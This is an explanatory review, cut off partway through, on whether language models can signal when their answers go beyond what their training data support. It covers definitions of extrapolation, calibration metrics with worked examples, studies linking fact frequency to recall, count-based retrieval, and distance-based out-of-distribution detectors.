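# Can language models be trained to signal when they are extrapolating beyond their training data?

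## What it means for a language model to extrapolate

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to answer every question the same way, by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. A chatbot asked for the capital of Rwanda, or for the birth year of a village council's clerk in 1840, responds with a fluent sentence containing a name or a number. Thousands of documents give the capital, but the clerk's birth year may not appear in any, and the chatbot's answer doesn't indicate this.

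Researchers would like language models to give a signal (a number, a phrase or a refusal) that warns the reader when an answer goes beyond what the training data can support. Whether training can produce such a signal is mostly an empirical question, but it is also partly one of definition. "Training data" and "beyond" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and a result about one meaning can easily be mistaken for a result about another.

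### Training, and two sets of training data

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous text collection, the pretraining data. After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns grammar and nearly all its facts this way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle.

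A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers give it further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts paired with good responses and train it to predict those responses token by token, as before. In preference optimization, they supply pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and shift probability towards the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and developers adjust it according to the score each answer receives. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that one variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, takes the score from a fixed rule that checks the answer, whereas older methods used a second network trained to imitate human preferences.

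These later stages use far less data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. But these stages affect the model more than the amount of data suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

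The network is a stack of layers. At each token, every layer receives a list of numbers and passes on a revised list, called a hidden state, which represents the text read so far. In a mid-sized model, a hidden state holds a few thousand numbers. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Some candidate signals use hidden states directly and ignore the words the model produces, because hidden states may contain information about familiarity that is missing from those words.

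A confidence signal usually needs its own training. Developers collect questions with known answers, record which ones the model gets right, and fit the signal to those results. These questions are called the calibration set, and "the training data" can also refer to them.

An out-of-distribution input is an input unlike those in some reference set, so the term tells us very little until someone names the set. Suppose a team fits a signal on 5,000 trivia questions and then tries it on a medical exam. The exam is out-of-distribution relative to the trivia, but the pretraining data very probably contain many medical textbooks, so the model may not be extrapolating beyond its training data. A trivia question about the winner of a county ploughing match has the same form and style as the 5,000 questions, but the pretraining data may contain nothing about it.

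Most published "out-of-distribution" tests of confidence signals are of the medical-exam kind. Good results on them show that a signal carries over to questions it was not fitted on, but they are weak evidence that the signal responds when a question goes beyond what the model knows.

Outsiders cannot inspect the pretraining data of most models. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the OLMo and Apertus models because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. Even with full access, the collections are so broad that it is hard to name anything they clearly lack. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4. The collection should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so a story with typos is almost certainly unfamiliar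 to the model. But a misspelled children's story is very different from the unfamiliar questions a large model might face. With large models, people tend to make the opposite error of mistaking familiar material for new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

### Three definitions of extrapolation

In school mathematics, extrapolating means extending a curve past the last data point. The usual definition in many dimensions uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, this is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins placed at those points. A model interpolates if a new input falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates otherwise.

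*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) describes a serious defect in this definition. It starts from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless their number exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions and a 148-digit number at 1,000, though these figures are only indicative because the theorem describes a limit. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, so the problem remains even if the data vary along a single curve, provided the curve winds through all the dimensions.

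Much the same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses to represent a picture and kept 10 of them at random. About 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, then fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 30 numbers, about 1 per cent did. Networks still classify images outside the hull well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under this definition, a model must extrapolate even to handle new data from the same source as its training data.

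*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes this geometric argument. It compressed the activity of the last hidden layer into the few dimensions along which it varies, and found that most test points then fell inside the hull. Whether a point counts as extrapolation therefore depends on the coordinates used. But the paper also concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, and both sides agree on that. These results come from image networks and synthetic data, but I see no reason to expect the definition to work better on a hidden state of several thousand numbers, and a warning that appears on nearly every question is useless.

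Under a second definition, based on density, a model extrapolates when few training examples lie near the input. This definition has the advantage of allowing degrees, and it fits the ordinary idea that a topic can be covered well or thinly. But "near" is hard to define. Two questions that differ only in a surname are almost the same string, yet thousands of pages may answer one and none the other. The probabilities from a model trained on the data are not a reliable measure of density either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of input than to the kind they were trained on.

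A third definition turns from the input to the answer. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, count a model as extrapolating when its prediction is underdetermined, meaning that many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the model's architecture and the training objective. In other words, many functions fit the data equally well and disagree at this input. Had the training run started from a different random seed, the answer might have been different too. (Their own method estimates this disagreement from a single trained model.)

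A small experiment by Madras and colleagues shows how the three definitions differ. They trained 20 networks of the same design on points from a noisy sine curve, with training points only between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and compared the networks' predictions from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely in the gap between 0 and 1, although it also contained no training data. By the convex hull definition, a prediction in the gap is interpolation, because in one dimension the hull is the whole stretch from −1 to 2. By the density definition it is extrapolation, because the region is empty. By the disagreement definition it is a mild case, perhaps misleadingly so, because networks of the same design tend to fill gaps in similar ways and can agree even where the data don't determine the answer.

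Density and underdetermination are also distinct for text. No document contains the sum of two random twelve-digit numbers, so by any narrow measure of distance it is far from the training data. But if the examples of addition in the pretraining data determine the rule, they also determine this answer. The clerk's birth year, by contrast, is underdetermined because dozens of years are equally consistent with everything the model has read.

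The definitions based on density and underdetermination are the useful ones for a warning signal. Density can in principle be estimated for an input before the model answers, and underdetermination concerns whether the data support the answer, which is what the reader cares about. From here on, extrapolation means answering where the training data are too sparse to determine what the answer should be. "Training data" means the pretraining data unless stated otherwise.

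### Unfamiliar, unknown and wrong

A signal might indicate that the input is unfamiliar, that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or that the answer is probably wrong. These usually occur together, so researchers may be tempted to measure one and report it as another. The table shows the possible combinations of familiarity and correctness.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input like much of the pretraining data | The capital of Rwanda | A popular misconception, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains |
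| Input unlike the pretraining data | The sum of two random twelve-digit numbers, if the model has learned the rule | The birth year of an obscure village clerk |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would pass the misconception and flag the sum. Both results are wrong if the detector is meant to catch errors, but right if it is meant to report whether the training data covered the input. A different tool would have to catch the misconception.

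Li and colleagues make this point most forcefully, in criticizing a decade of work on image classifiers. Their standard example is a network trained only to tell cats from dogs and then shown an airplane. If the airplane has the features the network uses to distinguish the two animals, the network will confidently label it a cat or a dog. Methods based on the network's uncertainty measure how unsure it is about which known label fits, while methods based on its internal features measure how far those features are from the ones seen in training. Neither tests whether the picture comes from a different source, and a network whose training didn't require it to learn that difference may not represent it at all. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard feature-distance score separated the dogs from the training classes barely better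 than chance.

I would not assume that all of this applies to language models, because training on trillions of tokens rewards a network for representing far more than the difference between a cat and a truck. I would still ask what each score measures.

Another complication is that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge. People do this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which classifies the errors of language models. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and several settings for picking tokens. If any version produces the correct answer, they class the original error as a semantic illusion, because the knowledge was accessible. If none does, they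 class the error as expressed uncertainty when any of the responses expresses doubt, and as a confabulation otherwise.

*HACK* (2025) similarly divides errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. It singles out errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Even a perfect signal for missing knowledge should not flag these errors.

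Kim and colleagues acknowledge that testing one more paraphrase could always reclassify a confabulation as an illusion, so any finding that the model lacks a piece of knowledge is provisional. Their test also can't distinguish facts that were absent from the pretraining data from facts that were present but badly learned. Across 14 published detection methods and two models, the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so much of what they caught was doubt that readers could already see in the answer.

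### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a confidence

A language model may spread its probability over several answers for two reasons. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data would remove. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) traces it to limited, biased or incomplete training data. The other is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much one knows, as with the toss of a fair coin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from language: "She watched the man with binoculars" has two readings, a request for a joke has countless good responses, and "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" can be reordered without changing its meaning. Extrapolation involves epistemic uncertainty, but a signal that measures only how widely the model spreads its probability will react to a request for a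 joke as well as to a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not cleanly separate, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that aleatoric uncertainty creates some epistemic uncertainty. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue from theory and experiment that the more ambiguous a next-token distribution is, the harder it is for a network to learn accurately. When many continuations are equally good, then, the model's probabilities are also a less reliable measure of how good each one is.

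Suppose a model, or a component attached to it, gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 80 per cent of answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers mainly use three measures to score confidence, and these reward different things.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance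 that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing while 1 is perfect.

Take ten answers. Five carry a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are right. Five carry 0.5, and two of those are right.

The group with confidence 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.3, and the group with confidence 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.1. The groups are equally large, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20.

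For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 1.65 in that group. Each answer at 0.5 adds 0.25, whether right or wrong, for a total of 1.25. The two groups sum to 2.90, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.29.

The AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, and the two tie in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

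Now change only the confidences and leave the answers alone.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.5 for the other | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for one group, 0.4 for the other | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a model that always states its average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless as a warning because no threshold separates any answer from any other. It still has a better Brier score than the original model, whose confidence partly distinguished better answers from worse ones. The middle row keeps the original model's ranking of answers and corrects the confidence values. Its AUROC is unchanged because relabelling the groups doesn't change their order.

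Studies of out-of-distribution detection use AUROC to measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while evaluations of confidence signals use it to measure how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.95 on the first task does not guarantee a high one on the second, as the examples of the misconception and the twelve-digit sum show.

Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of questions. A model might get 90 per cent of questions right on well-documented topics and 15 per cent on obscure ones. If the calibration set has four well-documented questions for every obscure one, the model's average accuracy on it is 75 per cent, and a model that assigns 0.75 confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. A user who asks only about obscure topics will see the same 0.75 on every answer, though 85 per cent of the answers will be wrong.

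## Whether confidence falls where training text is sparse

Pretraining doesn't teach a model to signal that it is extrapolating, but the model still computes a probability for every token. If those probabilities were spread over more tokens wherever the training text was sparse, developers would already have a warning and only need to display it. A full test would measure, for each question, how often the pretraining data mention the relevant fact, whether the model answers correctly, and how confident it is. Most of the research compares only the first two.

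### Counting facts in the training text

Nobody can read trillions of tokens to find every statement of a fact, so researchers estimate how often it appears. They write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris) and count the passages that contain both the subject and the object. The estimate is rough because a passage can mention both names without stating how they are related, or state the fact using other names.

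Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted sentences in English Wikipedia this way, allowing for aliases. They trained eight small models on the same text, about five billion tokens, and tested whether each model gave the right object a higher probability than the alternatives. The most accurate model, with 360 million parameters, was right on 33 per cent of facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and on 85 per cent of the rest.

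They also fitted a curve to the results. For that model, the estimated chance of a right answer after x matching sentences is 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^0.12, or 12 per cent with no matches, 34 per cent with 10 and 49 per cent with 100. The curve underestimates the chance for the most common facts. The chance is above zero even with no matches because a model can guess from related facts and the count misses some statements.

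The same pattern holds in a larger model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the pretraining documents that contained each fact's subject and object. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of recalling the fact was 0.93.

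That correlation is much less useful for judging a single fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count in each language that best separated the facts the model recalls from those it doesn't. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82 per cent of facts correctly. But the model recalls roughly 80 per cent of the English facts anyway, so always predicting success would do almost as well. In Spanish, the best cut-off was right only 60 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some facts that are rare in Spanish text carrying over from English, especially where the two languages share names and spellings. A low count in one language therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

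### Frequency as a shortcut

Frequency can also influence an answer without supplying any knowledge. France appears about 211 million times in the pretraining data of OLMo-2, a later family of open models, and Brazil about 67 million times. If asked which country is larger, a model that picks the more familiar name will wrongly answer France.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from throughout training and tried to predict each model's choices from three features: how often it had seen each name, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They then removed one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

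At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, name frequency was the most important feature in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Later in training, position in the question tended to become most important, followed by the true values, although some tasks skipped a stage. When comparing country sizes, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never progressed beyond choosing by position.

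To test whether the data caused the shortcut, Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch. The frequency of a country's name mattered much less when they selected training text that mentioned the countries about equally often. With ordinary text, the influence of frequency shrank during training but never disappeared, and the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

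Chan and colleagues measured models' choices, not their confidence, but the results still give a reason to doubt that a model must be less confident when it lacks knowledge. A model with a shortcut can produce an answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact, and it could give that answer a high probability.

### Uncertainty rises on average

Questions about obscure things may be harder for reasons other than obscurity. To isolate the effect of obscurity, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, built 283,455 multiple-choice questions that each fit two entities of the same type, one well known and one obscure. A question might fit two universities, for instance, with a different right answer for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and three postgraduate students judged 95.5 per cent of a sample of 200 pairs to be sound.

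Zong and colleagues measure an entity's frequency by its number of relationships in DBpedia, a structured database, rather than by its mentions in pretraining data. For open models, they base their uncertainty score on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

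Every model they tested was less accurate and more uncertain on the obscure entities. The results for Llama-3 8B, a model without instruction training, are especially relevant here:

| Llama-3 8B | Well-known entity | Obscure entity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no examples in the prompt | 65.9% | 53.8% |
| Uncertainty, no examples | 54.3 | 81.5 |
| Accuracy, with examples in the prompt | 75.6% | 61.0% |
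| Uncertainty, with examples | 21.9 | 23.8 |

Uncertainty rose by half when the prompt had no examples, but by only about 8 per cent when it included them, even though accuracy fell further in that case. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on the prompt format, and a warning threshold chosen for one format would be useless for the other.

For GPT-4o, Zong and colleagues used the model's own stated uncertainty. Without examples, stated uncertainty rose from 14.2 to 31.0, while the error rate rose from 6.1 to 14.2 per cent. This result is more encouraging, but it can't show what pretraining does alone, because OpenAI had given GPT-4o extensive post-training.

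The perplexity score also may not measure the model's confidence in its own answer. When Zong and colleagues use uncertainty to sort a model's results, they compute it for the question together with its correct answer. If the averages in the table use the same score, they show that the model assigns lower probability to the truth about obscure entities. The model could still be very confident in something false. A rare name may also raise the score by itself if the calculation includes the name.

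### Searching when confidence is low

A more practical test is to use the model's confidence to decide when to search for information. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to use. Searching for every sentence is slow and can bring in irrelevant text, so some systems search only when the model seems unsure. FLARE searches when the model gives a token low probability. DRAGIN combines several internal signals, including how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

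Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, replaced these signals with counts from the pretraining data. Their system makes two checks:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in OLMo-2's four-trillion-token pretraining collection. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia.
2. After each sentence, it extracts the claims and checks whether the two names in each claim ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the collection. If they never do, it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

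Min and colleagues tested the system with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 1,000 questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for four of their eight frequency groups.

| Average mentions of the names in the question | Questions | No search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
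| 1 to 10 | 117 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 28.2 |
| 51 to 100 | 66 | 27.3 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| More than 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

For names with at most 10 mentions, FLARE and DRAGIN did little or no better than a model with no search. DRAGIN did best in the group with 51 to 100 mentions, though that group has only 66 questions. Min and colleagues suggest that internal signals work better when the model has partly learned about an entity.

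The number of searches is more direct evidence about the signals, because FLARE and DRAGIN should have searched more often for rare names if low confidence tracked sparse training text. DRAGIN averaged 1.26 searches per question for names with no mentions and 1.25 for names with more than 5,000. FLARE searched less for the unmentioned names, averaging 0.97 searches per question compared with 1.37 for the most-mentioned names.

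One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and DRAGIN's signals marked that name as fairly certain. DRAGIN searched only when the model began to name the mother, and by then its query contained the wrong director.

QuCo-RAG's ten-point advantage is weaker evidence for corpus counts than it looks, because it searched about twice as often as the other two systems on these questions and words its queries differently. More searching isn't enough by itself, since a system that searched after every sentence got only 14.4 per cent of the questions with unmentioned names right. But something besides the choice of when to search also seems to matter. With only its first check switched on, QuCo-RAG scored 27.6 per cent overall, against 23.7 per cent for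 a baseline that ran the same kind of search on every question. Searching helped that baseline on common names too, so skipping those searches should have lowered QuCo-RAG's score.

Corpus counts also miss many errors. Min and colleagues examined false sentences from wrong answers on two sets of questions and found that the second check had caught only about half of them. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together in the collection, but the model stated the wrong relation between them. The check can also raise false alarms when the collection uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

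### Why an average says little about one question

The findings of Zong and colleagues are compatible with those of Min and colleagues. A score can be higher on average for unfamiliar material and still be a poor guide to any particular question, because scores also vary for many other reasons.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that variation can be in a small language model. The model had 318 million parameters and was trained entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Its perplexity averaged 31.3 on 92 descriptions of real historical events and 74.7 on 92 descriptions of invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was less than one in ten billion.

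The two groups nevertheless overlapped a great deal. The difference between the averages was only 1.04 times the typical spread within a group. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for telling invented events from real ones would be about 0.77. (The real scores are more lopsided, so this is only a rough guide.)

If this score were used as a warning, with the threshold halfway between the two averages, it would flag about 70 per cent of invented events and 30 per cent of real ones. Among 1,000 questions, of which 100 were about invented events, it would give 70 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so about four warnings in five would be wrong. Testing more events would make the averages more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the overlap between the two groups' scores.

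Mixing different kinds of text makes the problem worse. Ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229 in the same model, three times that of the invented events, which were easy to predict because they used common names and phrases. A single perplexity threshold for all prompts would therefore tend to flag ordinary Classical Chinese before it flagged the invented events.

### Written doubt follows the style of the corpus

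Chen and colleagues also asked whether models put their uncertainty into words. Their models had only been pretrained, so any expressions of doubt came from imitating text. The researchers generated many answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions and counted phrases such as "I don't know".

The Classical Chinese model used phrases expressing uncertainty in 8.3 per cent of answers to familiar questions and 3.5 per cent of answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the historical texts, where officials say "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model learned the phrase as part of how officials answer familiar kinds of questions.

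Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models. The English models expressed doubt in about 3 to 6 per cent of answers, with no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models, which were trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never expressed doubt. When given the words "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest GPT-2 model continued with "6.6 billion people".

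The tests used small models and few questions. The eight models had between 110 million and 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. The English test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese test used five of each. The Classical Chinese percentages are averages over seven checkpoints from a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive. Counting set phrases also misses doubt that a model expresses in other ways. The study shows that small models can learn phrases that express doubt without using them when they lack knowledge, but it can't rule out that much larger models learn to do so from pretraining alone.

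Evidence from larger models also suggests that hedging depends on style. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of confidence in public text collections and found that they varied with the type of writing. "100 per cent" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people expressing certainty. Expressions that were common in these collections also tended to be common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Ulmer and colleagues could not tell whether the models had trained on these collections, so this is only indirect evidence that the phrases came from pretraining data.

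Fine-tuning can also affect how confident a model sounds. In three of the four fine-tuning datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, phrases that strengthened a claim outnumbered phrases that weakened one, although many phrases were ambiguous.

They also asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed some uncertainty. In a neutral setting, most models did so far less consistently. The difference therefore came from the social setting, much as it did for the foolish minister.

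*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that models failed to match hedging phrases consistently to their confidence, even in short factual answers, where hedging should be easiest to interpret. A "probably" from a model that was not specifically trained to use the word is therefore weak evidence about what the model knows.

### Drift toward a constant guess

An older finding about neural networks suggests what a model might do if it doesn't hesitate when it lacks knowledge. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that classify inputs or estimate quantities. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often moved toward a fixed value. This value was close to the best constant guess, the single output that would give the lowest average error on the training data if the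 network had to ignore its input.

For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the best constant guess is roughly the average age in its training data. For a network trained on 70 per cent cats and 30 per cent dogs, it is a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activity inside the network. The fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input then have more influence on the output. (Methods that measure distances between hidden states look for related traces of unfamiliarity.)

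Kang and colleagues did not test chatbots answering questions, so applying their finding to chatbots takes some guesswork. A language model that ignored its whole prompt would do best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. But a question about an obscure person is only partly unfamiliar, because the name is new but the form is common. The model will presumably drift toward the typical answers to questions of that form.

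Whether sparse training text lowers a model's confidence depends on how varied the typical answers are. If the model knows nothing about a village clerk, it might spread its probability over a hundred plausible birth years and give each about 1 per cent, which would be a clear warning. But suppose someone asks for the original language of an obscure film, and nine in ten films in the training data are in English. The model could answer "English" with a probability of 0.9 without knowing anything about the film. It might give the same probability for a film it knows well, so the probability alone would not distinguish the two cases.

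This would explain why uncertainty rises on average for rare entities but is unreliable for single questions. It also fits some of the errors above. The population that GPT-2 gave for Mars is about that of Earth in the mid-2000s, and Igor Maslennikov, a Soviet film director, is a plausible guess for a film with "Russian" in its title. However, a few examples can't establish the mechanism. A test would have to compare a model's answers about unfamiliar entities with the typical answers in its training data. If the mechanism is right, developers could change the default, for instance by fine-tuning the model to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".

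## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Because a model's probabilities and phrasing are poor guides to whether it saw little similar text in training, developers have also tried to measure unfamiliarity directly. Many detectors compare a new input with a reference set of texts and score how different it is. These detectors are easy to build because they don't require answers labeled as right or wrong, but someone has to check separately whether high scores go with wrong answers. The choice of reference set matters just as much, because it is almost never the pretraining data.

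### The Mahalanobis distance

Researchers can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. The standard detector measures how far a new input's point lies from the points of the reference set:

1. Run the model on every text in the reference set and record one hidden state per text, usually the average over its tokens at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the mean of these states and their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.
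3. Record the new input's hidden state in the same way and compute its distance from the mean, giving less weight to differences in directions where the reference states vary widely.

For a hidden state h, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with mean (0, 0), variances 9 and 0.25, and no correlation. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, 3 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so its distance is 1. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, so its distance is 4. In ordinary distance the second point is nearer, but the reference texts almost never produce a second number that large. (Some papers leave out the square root and would report 1 and 16, which doesn't change the order.)

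The distance also depends on correlation. If both variances were 1 and the correlation 0.9, the point (1, 1) would have a distance of about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) a distance of about 4.5, because 1 and −1 are each ordinary values but rarely occur together.

The method requires a reference set with more texts than the hidden state has dimensions, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. The reference states should also form a single cluster shaped roughly like a stretched ball. If they form two separate clusters, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and an input at the mean gets a distance of zero. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a variant, robust density estimation, that handles irregular shapes and stray points in the reference set better.

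### Comparing with a background set

A text can also be far from the reference set because it is rare in general, which has nothing to do with the task. To remove this effect, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the input's squared distance from the reference set minus its squared distance from a broad background set. A positive score means that the input is more like the background than like the reference set.

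In the first example above, suppose the background states have mean (0, 0) and variances 9 and 4. The points (12, 0) and (0, 2) both have a plain distance of 4 from the reference set, or 16 when squared. Their squared distances from the background are 16 and 1, so their relative scores are 0 and 15. An extreme first number doesn't raise the relative score because the first number varies equally in both sets, whereas an extreme second number raises it a lot because the second number varies much less in the reference set.

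Ren and colleagues tested the method on models that predate current chatbots. One was PEGASUS, a summarization model they fine-tuned on BBC news articles. They used 10,000 of those articles as the reference set and web pages from the C4 collection as the background. The table shows the AUROC for separating BBC articles from other kinds of text.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Articles from 38 publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
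|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was more confident about them than about BBC articles. Its confidence was sometimes badly misplaced, and a common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues suggest that such failures explain why the summary's distance was so informative, since these summaries are very different from the ones in the fine-tuning data.

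The relative distance detects inputs that resemble general web text more than BBC news, but it can miss an input that resembles neither. In the two-number example, the point (12, 0) is far from both sets and still scores 0. A broad web collection is the closest available substitute for pretraining data, so the relative distance can miss the inputs most likely to take a model beyond its pretraining data.

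### AP-OOD

Averaging hidden states over all the tokens in a text loses information. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no measure of distance between averages can tell the texts apart. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use this case in *AP-OOD* to motivate a detector that learns which tokens to weight.

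Their detector has a number of heads, each with a learned list of numbers called a query. For each text, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies each token's hidden state by the query, number by number, and adds up the results. Tokens that point in the same direction as the query get high values.
2. It converts these values into weights that sum to 1 and computes the weighted average of the values.
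3. It computes the same weighted average over all the tokens in the reference set, and squares the difference between the two.

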